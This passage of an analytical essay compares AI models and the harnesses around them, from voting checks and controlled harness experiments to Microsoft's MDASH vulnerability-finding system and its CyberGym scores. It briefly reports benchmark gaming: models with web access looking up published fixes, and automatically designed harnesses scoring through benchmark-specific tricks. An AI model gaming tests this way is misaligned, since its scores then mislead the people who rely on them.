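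Voting can serve as the check. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had small models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They sampled each move repeatedly until one answer led by k votes. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where p is the chance that a single vote is right. With p = 0.99, a three-vote lead gives a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and a four-vote lead gives 99%.

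This only works if someone can divide the task into small steps and the right answer is the most likely one at every step. *LEAD* (2026) tried voting on a different puzzle, in which a few steps were much harder than the rest. On those steps the model consistently chose the same wrong move, so extra votes did not correct it. Weak models can also be bad at checking work. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a small Qwen model that reviewed its own steps replaced two thirds of them, and its success rate on a chemistry task fell from 16% to 12%.

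### Substitutes and complements

A harness and a model are substitutes on a task if a better harness raises a weak model's success rate more than a strong model's. A follower then narrows the gap by adopting the better harness, even if the leader installs it too. If the better harness helps the strong model more, the two are complements, and the gap widens even if the follower copies the leader's harness.

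The step-by-step check can do either, depending on the length of the task.

| Task length | Reliability per step | Success without the check | Success with the check | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 95% | 36% | 81% | 45 |
| 20 steps | 99% | 82% | 96% | 14 |
| 200 steps | 95% | 0% | 12% | 12 |
| 200 steps | 99% | 13% | 67% | 53 |

The check cuts the gap between the models from 46 points to 15 on the 20-step task, but widens it from 13 points to 54 on the 200-step task. The same check removes about four fifths of each model's errors on both tasks, but the strong model has little left to gain on short tasks, and the weak model still makes too many errors to finish long ones.

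Experiments on programming fit this quite well. Hu and colleagues compared an elaborate harness with a minimal one. In repairing reported faults, the elaborate harness's advantage shrank from 6 points to under 3 as Alibaba's Qwen models improved. In writing whole programs from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, also suggests that the model and the harness are substitutes in fault repair. Success ranged from 34% to 54% across harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73% to 78% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that the advantage may also have shrunk because developers trained newer models on this kind of task. If so, the labs have trained the models to do part of what the harness did.

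The evidence that models and harnesses are complements is weaker for office and research tasks. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. Instead, on the harder tasks, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, the most of any model, though it was the strongest Anthropic model tested. But that figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points, below the 20 points for the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Ali and colleagues, who work for Writer, a company that sells the harness they tested, found that it cut costs for all six models but improved quality mainly for the stronger ones. Their test covered only 22 tasks.

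A harness's advantage can depend on the number of attempts too. Kim, Seo and colleagues gave a 20-billion-parameter model a harness tuned for predicting criminal charges. On a single attempt, it beat a 120-billion-parameter model with a basic harness by 16 points. When each model had 64 attempts per case and needed only one success, the smaller model fell 4 points behind. The harness mostly made the small model more consistent on cases it could already solve. On the hardest questions in two other benchmarks, none of the harnesses they selected lifted the weaker system above the stronger one.

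A follower can also have a strong model write the harness for a weaker one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports large and consistent gains for weak models from harnesses that stronger models built. The follower pays for the frontier model once and runs the cheaper one after that, much as Unilever and Microsoft did with trade claims.

The boundary between substitutes and complements should move as models improve. Once the follower gets 99% of steps right and the leader 99.9%, the check raises the follower's success rate on the 200-step task from 13% to 67% and the leader's from 82% to 96%, so harness and model have become substitutes on that task. On a task of 2,000 steps, even with the check, the follower succeeds only 2% of the time and the leader 67%.

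## Controlled comparisons: the same model in different harnesses

Experiments that keep the model fixed and change only the harness show how much existing harnesses add. Early estimates were high. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a model after training, including harnesses. Gundlach and colleagues report that the review found some were worth as much as 10 to 100 times more pretraining compute. One early harness, LATS, was worth about 10 times more. Harnesses have since become much more complex, and the experiments of 2026 seem to contradict each other. One found that changing the harness could cut costs a hundredfold, while others found that it made no more difference than running the same system twice.

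### Specialised and general harnesses

The hundredfold figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public record of the accuracy and cost of AI agents on benchmarks in programming, web browsing and scientific work. Their data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. HAL usually runs each model in two harnesses, one made for the benchmark and a general one in which the model acts only by writing Python code.

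In the strongest cases, the specialised harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so the saving equals roughly two years of progress. Results varied a lot between benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a harness that makes the model debug its own work consistently raised accuracy and lowered cost. On GAIA, whose questions require web searches and reading files, the specialised harness helped some models and hurt others. A model that beat another in one GAIA harness had only about a 58% chance of beating it in the other.

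Gundlach and colleagues also used a regression to compare the importance of harnesses and models. They first predicted the log-odds of each score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding a term for each model improved the fit, but adding a term for each harness instead improved it more.

This doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model. HAL used most of the harnesses on only one benchmark, so a harness's term can capture how well it suits that benchmark. Each model has a single term for all benchmarks, which can't capture unusually good performance on one of them. Controlling for cost also hides part of a model's advantage, because better models often cost more. The savings also depend on which general harness HAL used, and the specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge.

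### The labs' own harnesses against simple ones

Claude models did exceptionally well on one HAL benchmark when they ran in Claude Code. This is one reason Gundlach and colleagues suspect that harnesses will increase concentration. If labs gain a lot from developing a model and a harness together, their own harnesses should beat good outside ones.

In February 2026, METR published a test of how the harness affects a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes about half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, reads the result and takes another. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's own Triframe, in which some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them.

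Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (random resamples) of METR's results, which is about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which slightly favors Triframe. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever harness they used. Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off at 8 million, so METR repeated that test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. METR also cautions that its adaptations of the two products were rough, and that both products are mostly for people who check in on the work, whereas the test ran unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering more help to a user who didn't exist. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better, although METR doubts that it would have more than doubled the time horizon.

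METR compared each product with whichever of two simple harnesses, ReAct or Triframe, suited its model better. Its preliminary results suggested that this was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

A larger experiment also found little difference between harnesses. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source programs. The harnesses were Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On easier tasks, Claude Code led by about two points, but the lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A DeepSeek model also did no better in DeepSeek's own harness than in the other three.

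In an apparent counterexample, Starace found that Opus 4.7 scored 56% on GAIA in a simple loop and 84% in a harness that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points across all three harnesses tested. But the experiment partly compared tools, because the simple loop had a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The third harness had the same tools as the planner-actor-rater design, but wrote one plan and then carried it out. Compared with the simple loop, these two harnesses raised Opus's odds of a right answer by similar factors, 3.3 and 3.6, so the extra roles seem to have added little for Opus beyond what a plan and those tools provided.

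### Differences that come from chance

A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. To measure this, Liu and Han reran many of the same combinations. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, the results for eight of the twelve harness comparisons ruled out a true gap of more than five points.

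Most other studies include few reruns or none. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% |

The largest difference, 8 points, amounts to four tasks, and its 95% interval just reaches zero.

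Chance produces a larger gap between the best and worst of several harnesses than between just two. Suppose that every score has a random error of about 3 points. Two equally good harnesses will then differ by about 3 points on average, and the best and worst of six equally good ones by nearly 8. Random error of this size could explain many of the smaller published ranges, but it can't explain the largest, such as the 19.4 points that Hu and colleagues found between the best and worst harness for one model on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

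The way researchers connect a harness to a benchmark can matter more than the harness itself. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. A company that set up its own harness carefully and a rival's carelessly could therefore report a large advantage. Web access can also distort results. In early runs, which Liu and Han discarded, DeepSeek and Qwen models with internet access looked up the published repair in 71% of attempts, so a harness with better web tools might have scored higher without being better at programming.

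Some differences between harnesses persist across repeated runs, but they depend on the model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode solved 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. In 34 of those attempts, the model's answer hit a length limit and OpenCode stopped, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. Adding the same instruction to OpenCode did not clearly recover the lost tasks, so these early stops may not fully explain the gap.

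### Does a harness improve with each release?

If harness engineering gives a company a growing advantage, newer releases of its harness should score higher with the same model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's programming harness. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice with the same Qwen model.

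The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with an average of 30.5% and no significant trend. One of the earliest releases had the highest score. The average number of tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest. One release solved 26% of the tasks, the same share as its predecessor from the day before, but used 52% more tokens. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presented their output, and every automatic check had passed.

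Two runs of the same release gave different results on about 12% of tasks. At that rate, chance alone would spread the scores of 35 equally good releases over about 10 points. The observed spread was 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others, but the test could have missed a slow improvement of a few points. A ten-minute limit on each task may also have lowered the scores of newer releases, which took more steps.

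Liu and Han ran a smaller test of the same kind with Claude Opus 5. The model solved 34 of the 45 hardest tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code, against 35 or 36 in a current one. The old release also cost less than half as much per task, mainly because it did not turn on the model's extended reasoning by default. A year of work on one of the most popular harnesses made no measurable difference to the model's success on these tasks. Much of that work may have gone into improvements that such tests don't measure, like making the product more pleasant to use.

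### Cost varies more than accuracy

Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose per solved task. This figure is doubtful because their numbers imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per step, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness that resends its instructions and the record of earlier work at every step should need far more than 750. Vats and Golev used each harness's reported total, and they mention accounting differences as a possible cause of the gap. Goose may leave most of the resent text out of its total.

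Liu and Han calculated the cost of each run from its token counts and found smaller differences. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the most expensive harness cost only 5% more than the cheapest. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. But sending fewer instructions doesn't always make a harness cheaper. One DeepSeek model took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the longer record in mini-SWE-agent cancelled the savings from its shorter instructions.

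At Gundlach and colleagues' rate of a tenfold fall in price each year, these differences convert into months of progress.

| Comparison | Cost or token ratio | Months of falling prices |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, smallest difference | 1.05 | less than 1 |
| Liu and Han, largest difference | 3.2 | 6 |
| Vats and Golev, as reported | about 41 | 19 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, strongest cases | about 100 | 24 |

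The studies are easier to reconcile if we separate cost from accuracy and consider what each harness was compared with. The hundredfold saving is the best result for a specialised harness against one particular general harness. METR, like Liu and Han, compared competent harnesses on work that mostly requires a command line, which even the simplest of them provides. A company can gain a great deal by fixing a harness that lacks the right tools or wastes tokens, but if it already has a competent simple harness, a more elaborate one will probably add little accuracy, at least in programming.

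### Harnesses designed by AI

In 2026, several groups let models improve harnesses automatically. A model reads the records of failed attempts, edits the harness, tests the new version on a set of tasks and repeats. The reported gains are often large. *Self-Harness* (2026) raised the open-weight model GLM-5 from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. It also improved results on tasks not used to design the harness, for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. *AutoSaddler* (2026) raised scores on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 from 40% to 50%, and a harness it designed with one model added 5.6 points when used with another.

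Such gains can come from better engineering, but also from extra compute or tricks that work only on the benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Harness-Delta Attribution*. They gave the original harness as much compute as the new one used, to see how much of the gain more attempts could explain. They also disabled the benchmark-specific tricks in the new harness and measured how far its score fell.

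In the 21 cases with a significant gain, tricks accounted for 54% of it on average and extra compute for 14%, so at most about a third was real improvement. The most extreme example was a harness for household tasks in a simulated world. It scored 100% with a tiny model, but it consisted of 503 lines of fixed rules and never called the model. In programming, most of the gain remained after subtracting tricks and extra compute, but two of the five improved harnesses did worse than the original on new tasks. When Claude Opus 4.8 redesigned its own programming harness, its score did not change.

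Repeated attempts can also raise scores more than automatic harness redesign on the same budget. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Three models averaged 68.2% with one attempt in the original harness. Their average rose to 72.3% when each model made five attempts and chose the best, but fell to 67.4% with automatic redesign. When both methods could use the benchmark's tests, repeated attempts scored 82.0%, compared with 69.7% for a single attempt in the redesigned harness.

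Redesigning the harness did better on long games with unfamiliar rules, where the model gets frequent feedback. Even when the starting harnesses were already well made, redesigning them for each game beat repeated refinement of the model's play, by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on EdgeBench.

These findings count against the idea that a follower can automatically design one harness that makes its model better at everything. They are less discouraging for a company with a narrow, repetitive task. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) improved a harness on three tasks in one area of AI research, and the gains carried over to similar tasks and to a new model, but not clearly to unrelated tasks. A firm that processes the same kind of trade claim every day only needs gains that carry over to similar claims, so a rule fitted to its own claims may work well as long as they don't change much.

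### Do stronger models gain less?

The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard shows the same shrinking advantage that Hu and colleagues measured in fault repair. The OpenHands harness led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by 5.5 with a stronger model. *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which compares each model's best harness with no harness, shows the same pattern in reasoning over long texts.

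| Model | No harness | Best harness | Gain (points) | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 38.5% | 38.5 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 33 | 7-fold |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 25% | 15 | 3-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 68% | 8 | 1.4-fold |

The odds also rose least for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a strong model's smaller room to improve only partly explains this. The choice of harness still mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, as its score fell to 40.5% in OpenCode, well below its score with no harness.

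*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five harnesses on very small models, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. The advantage of a good harness appeared to grow or shrink with model size, depending on which weaker harness was the baseline. The gap between the best and worst harness grew slightly with size, but the uncertainty was large enough that it may actually have shrunk slightly. Along with Starace's results for Opus, this makes it unsafe to assume that better models will make harnesses unimportant. The clearest evidence of shrinking gains is in fault repair, where the best models now solve almost everything on the older tests.

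### How much of a gap between models can a harness close?

A good harness can lift a small model above a larger one that has none. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, a stronger model built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, and the best one raised it above plain GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks. But a lab or its customers can put the larger model in a harness too. On *LongHarness Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 60 points when neither had a harness, and by 29.5, about half as much, when each had its best one.

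In programming, where both models had a working harness, the harness has a smaller effect. Opus 5.5 scored at least 36 out of 45 on the hardest tasks in every harness Liu and Han tested. The highest score from any other developer's model was 27, by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in OpenCode. The gap between these two models was about 16 tasks when both used mini-SWE-agent and 11 when each used its best harness, a reduction of about a third.

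DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's predecessor was about eight months behind the leader in Epoch AI's list from early August. If the newer model has a similar lag and progress on these tasks has been steady, closing a third of the gap is roughly equivalent to a little under three months of progress. That is the most favourable case in the experiment. On the larger set of easier tasks, the same change of harness raised the DeepSeek model's score by less than 2 points, and no harness was clearly better when Liu and Han averaged over all seven models on the hardest tasks. For a company that already has a competent harness, the usual gain in programming is therefore probably close to zero months.

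A bad match between model and harness can also erase a company's existing lead. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B beat the older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by about 8 points when both ran in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent. But in OpenCode, the newer model scored 70.1%, slightly below the older model's score in mini-SWE-agent.

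## A deployed system: Microsoft's vulnerability finder against the leading models

Most of the harnesses in the controlled comparisons did general programming work. Microsoft's MDASH ("multi-model agentic scanning harness") has the narrower job of finding security vulnerabilities in source code. A harness should help most when its results can be checked well, and running the program can often confirm a suspected vulnerability. Microsoft uses MDASH's May 2026 score to argue that the lasting advantage lies in the harness.

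### How MDASH works

Several members of the team that built MDASH had won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. According to Microsoft, MDASH has more than 100 specialised agents, each with its own instructions, tools and rule for when to stop. It takes code through five stages.

In the prepare stage, MDASH indexes the source code and studies its past changes to work out which parts an attacker could reach. In the scan stage, "auditor" agents read those parts and report suspected flaws, with their evidence. Scanning tends to produce many false alarms, so in the validate stage a second group of agents debates whether an attacker could reach and use each reported flaw. The fourth stage merges reports of the same flaw, so that nobody investigates it twice. In the prove stage, MDASH writes an input that should trigger the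 flaw and runs the program on it. Some kinds of flaw can't be tested this way, and for those the debate is the last check.

The agents run on a panel of models that Microsoft can change. One leading model does the hardest reasoning, a second gives an independent opinion, and smaller distilled models do the high-volume debating cheaply. Microsoft treats a suspicion as more credible when the debater fails to refute it. Kohli's work on shared errors is a reason for some caution here, because different models often make the same mistake. The prove stage doesn't have this weakness, because it checks whether the program actually fails on the input.

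Experts can add plugins that supply knowledge the models lack. Much of Windows is private code with its own conventions, which no model could have learned from public text. One plugin can build valid test files for a Windows component that manages log files, and Microsoft credits the plugin with part of the system's high score on that component. In Teece's terms, this knowledge is a complementary asset. Anthropic could copy the five stages from Microsoft's description, but it couldn't easily copy what Microsoft's engineers know about unpublished code.

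### Results on Microsoft's own code

Microsoft planted 21 flaws in a private test program, and MDASH found all of them with no false alarms. In old versions of two Windows components, it found 96% of 28 flaws Microsoft had confirmed over five years in one and all 7 in the other. Engineers also used it to find 16 new Windows vulnerabilities, four of them critical, which Microsoft disclosed in May.

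The samples are small. The 95% confidence intervals include true success rates as low as 59% for 7 out of 7 and about 82% for 27 out of 28. Microsoft also designed the agents by studying past flaws and their patches. If these 35 cases were among them, the system had an advantage that it won't have with new flaws. Microsoft considers the 16 new vulnerabilities better evidence about future performance, which seems right because it couldn't have tuned the system to flaws that weren't yet known.

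The absence of false alarms is less impressive than it looks because the practice program had 21 flaws in a single driver. False alarms are a much bigger problem in real programs, where flaws are rare. Microsoft's account doesn't give the number of false alarms in the Windows scans.

The Windows results also lack a baseline. Microsoft explains why a single model would tend to miss two of the new flaws, but it doesn't report running one on the same code. The results are good evidence that MDASH is useful, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it beats a leading model in a plain harness. Microsoft has been confident enough to offer MDASH more widely. Only a small group of customers was testing it in May, and *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government* (Phillips, 2026) announced it for US government agencies in September.

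### What CyberGym measures

The comparison with other companies' models comes from *CyberGym*, a test that Wang, Shi and colleagues built from 1,507 flaws found by Google's automated testing service in 188 open-source projects. For each flaw, a system must produce an input that crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one.

The benchmark has four levels. At level 0, the system gets only the flawed source code. Level 1 adds a written description of the flaw, level 2 adds a crash report, and level 3 adds the patch and the repaired code. Microsoft used level 1, as most entrants do, so its system was given a rough idea of the flaw and had to locate and trigger it. MDASH's debating and merging stages probably matter less here than in Windows, where the system must determine which of many suspected flaws are real.

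MDASH scored 88.45% in May, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81.8%. It solved about 81 more tasks than Mythos Preview, too many to attribute to chance. But entrants run the benchmark themselves, and GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* reports that no independent party had verified any of the scores.

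Some of the tasks are also flawed, which the scoring rule does not account for. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338, or 22.4%. In 110 of these, the description and the patch both point to a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report. In others, the "repaired" program still contains a flaw that fits the description, so a correct input may crash both versions and be scored as a failure. Microsoft had also run into vague task descriptions. In 82% of the cases where MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code, the description named no function or file.

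An input can also pass by triggering the wrong flaw. Ding and Wu examined a complete run by the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which passed 85.3% of tasks under the ordinary rule and 78.8% when the input had to trigger the intended flaw. A language model made most of the judgements about which flaw was triggered, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the drop of 6.5 points is larger than MDASH's lead over Mythos Preview. If a system that tries more inputs triggers the wrong flaw more often, part of that lead could come from such passes.

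### A small model takes over most of the work

In July 2026, Microsoft added its own model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, to MDASH. The model has 137 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion for each token, which makes it cheap to run. It handles up to 90% of tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handles the hardest ones. (Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) puts the share at roughly 95%, citing David Weston, a Microsoft security executive.) Microsoft AI announced a CyberGym score of 95.95%, at half the cost of MDASH's previous best combination, which used three OpenAI models.

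A saving of half is smaller than one might expect when a cheap model does nine tenths of the tasks. If that model does its share for a tenth of what the work used to cost, the total bill falls by half only if that work made up about 56% of the old bill. The other 44% still goes to GPT-5.4 and makes up nearly nine tenths of the new bill. The hard cases are few but expensive, and The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* observes that Microsoft still depends on OpenAI for them.

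The small model is weak by itself. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that, in a simple harness, the model scored 31% on CVEBench, a test involving flaws in web applications, and zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. These low scores may partly reflect refusal rather than inability, because Microsoft trained the model for defensive work and not for attacks.

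Microsoft developed the model and MDASH together. Gundlach and colleagues expected the labs to have this advantage over outsiders. Because Microsoft trained the model itself, the second version of MDASH is no longer purely an example of system-level engineering.

### Three scoring rules

The July announcement put the new system 12 points above Mythos. On August 13, Microsoft AI removed that figure and added a note that the 96% was an "any-crash" score, which counts an input that triggers any flaw, including a previously unknown one. Under the "any-of" rule, at least one of the system's inputs must match the known flaw. The final-submission rule, which CyberGym introduced in July, is stricter. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that a system can test inputs and learn from the crashes, but it must choose one input as final, and only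 that one counts.

| MDASH version | Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May, other companies' models | Target flaw, probably any-of | 88.45% |
| July, with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Any crash | 95.95% |
| July, with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Target flaw, any-of | 90.4% |
| July, with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Target flaw, final submission | 86.3% |

Mythos Preview's 83.1% is its score for reproducing the target flaw. It had one attempt per task, according to a page of notes on Anthropic's tests, also titled *CyberGym*. The 12-point lead therefore came from applying a looser rule to Microsoft's system than to Anthropic's model. Under the two stricter rules, the lead is between 3 and 7 points.

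The model card has the same problem. It credits the small model with raising MDASH's score from 88.4% to 95.95%, but if the May score used the any-of rule, the comparable new score is 90.4%, an improvement of about 2 points. The small model mostly reduced Microsoft's costs. That is still a considerable achievement, and it fits the earlier evidence that routing reduces cost more than it improves accuracy.

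### The leaderboard since May

Other companies soon passed Microsoft. TrendAI (2026), the business security arm of Trend Micro, announced a score of 97% on August 26, compared with 93.2% for the previous leader. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC listed most of the other top places around that time.

| Place, late August 2026 | Entry | Organisation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AESIR | TrendAI | 97% |
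| 2 | Previous leader | apparently Sangfor | 93.2% |
| 3 | Whitzard | Fudan University | 91.2% |
| 4 | MDASH | Microsoft | 91.0% |
| 5 | Wiz Atlas | Wiz | 90.9% |
| 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 84.5% |
| 12 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% |

MDASH's 91.0% is higher than the 86.3% Microsoft reported two weeks earlier. Microsoft may have submitted a new run, or the two figures may follow different rules. The security company NSFOCUS reports reaching first place with 95.02%. That score would have been second in this table, so the order has probably changed since.

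Specialised systems held all of the top five places, while the labs' own entries had barely improved since Mythos Preview. KOCPC concludes that the contest is now between systems rather than models. That fairly describes the leaderboard, but partly because CyberGym no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. In Ding and Wu's run, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was well behind the leaders on Epoch AI's cyber index.

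In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security start-up depthfirst calls for the industry to move on, warning that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than useful skill. GLM-5.3 passed 90% of the tasks in which Ding and Wu's audit found no inconsistency and 69% of the others. A system that scores 97% fails only about 45 tasks, so it must pass at least 87% of the inconsistent ones. Many attempts, or familiarity with the benchmark's quirks, could help with those as much as a better understanding of code would.

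Newer, harder benchmarks such as ExploitGym do reveal large gaps between models, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which also finds that Mythos Preview was a big advance in turning flaws into working attacks. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor to CyberGym with 920 tasks, requires a system to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. That is much closer to the work Microsoft built MDASH to do, so an MDASH score on it would be more informative than a gain of another point or two on CyberGym's level 1.

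### How much of the lead comes from the harness?

Higher spending may explain part of MDASH's lead in May, along with its harness and mix of models. Microsoft doesn't give a cost per task, so MDASH's runs may have cost far more than Mythos Preview's. Mythos Preview failed about 255 tasks, and it would have matched MDASH if extra attempts had recovered just under a third of them. CyberGym provides crash feedback, which makes extra attempts useful.

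Two tests would settle most of this. The first is to run Mythos inside MDASH. A score well above 88.45% would mean that the model still matters a great deal and that Anthropic could retake the lead with a similar harness. A score close to 88.45% would mean either that the harness had made the choice of model unimportant or that the benchmark was too easy to show a difference, so the test should also use harder tasks. The second test is to give Mythos in its own harness the same budget as MDASH.

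Microsoft was well placed to run the first test because it was among the companies with access to Mythos Preview and had built MDASH to make switching models easy. No result from either test appears to be public. Microsoft is more careful in the body of its post than in the opening, and writes only that the results "suggest" the surrounding system contributed substantially.

The nearest substitutes compare the same main model in different systems.

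| Main model | Score in another harness | Score in a specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 85.3% (Ding and Wu) | 95.0% (NSFOCUS) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% (notes on Anthropic's tests) | 97% (TrendAI) |

The second row is less trustworthy, despite the larger gain. TrendAI's system uses seven models from four providers, with Opus 4.6 as the main one. According to KOCPC, it tries conventional automated testing, guided by a store of known vulnerabilities, before it calls any model. Every flaw in CyberGym is already public, so the store may contain some of the answers. TrendAI cautions in a note to its Japanese announcement, *CyberGymリーダーボードで首位*, that the score measures neither the discovery of unknown flaws nor protection in real use.

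The NSFOCUS result is cleaner because NSFOCUS turned off memory between tasks, so its system could not reuse earlier answers, though it does give the model reusable instructions for reproducing flaws. If both runs used the same scoring rule, the harness removed about two thirds of GLM-5.3's failures. That effect is much larger than the controlled comparisons found in general programming, as one would expect on a narrow task with a good checker.

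NSFOCUS's result also supports Microsoft's argument better than Microsoft's own system does. MDASH relies on an OpenAI model for its hardest reasoning, and its score might fall if OpenAI withdrew or repriced the model. NSFOCUS used a model that anyone can download, and scored 11 points above Mythos 5. So on this benchmark, a company can have the best system without access to the best model. Whether the same holds for finding unknown flaws is a separate question, and the tests of small models on Mythos's own discoveries are more direct evidence on it.

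### How long a harness's lead lasts

An earlier CyberGym result gives some idea of how durable such a lead is. In late 2025, the best published score was about 28%, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* describes a harness that scored about 53% on roughly 1,320 of the tasks. The company developed the harness on 50 other tasks and recorded how much each change added to the score.

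| Change | Success on the 50 development tasks |
|---|---|
| Basic agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% |
| Same agent with GPT-5 | 30% |
| Explain how the test runs the program | 38% |
| Let the agent add debugging messages and rebuild the program | 41% |
| Give that job to a separate agent | 48% |
| Let the main agent delegate small jobs | 51% |

Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points, so the smaller steps could be luck. The whole harness added about 21 points to GPT-5's score, and changing the model added another 8. The headline comparison of 28% with 53% includes both gains.

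Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported a score of 50%, which eliminated nearly all of depthfirst's lead without using depthfirst's harness. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was 30 points above depthfirst's old score.

depthfirst replies that the two kinds of improvement add up, because it can put the new model in its harness. If the harness multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of success by as much as it did GPT-5's, the combination would score about 71%. That is plausible, but depthfirst gives no such result, and some of its changes would probably help a better model less. The jump from 30% to 38% came from telling the agent that the right input really would crash the program, because the agent had been concluding that the test was broken and giving up. A more capable model might not need telling. The debugging messages are different, since they report what the program does as it runs,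 and a model that can only read the source code has to guess at that however capable it is.

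## Replications: small and open models on the same security flaws

CyberGym gives each system a description of the flaw it must reproduce. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had gone further and found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both free operating systems. If only Mythos could find such flaws, a company without access to it couldn't catch up by writing better software around a weaker model. Several security researchers tested whether Mythos was necessary by giving the same code to models that anyone could use.

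### Small models on isolated code

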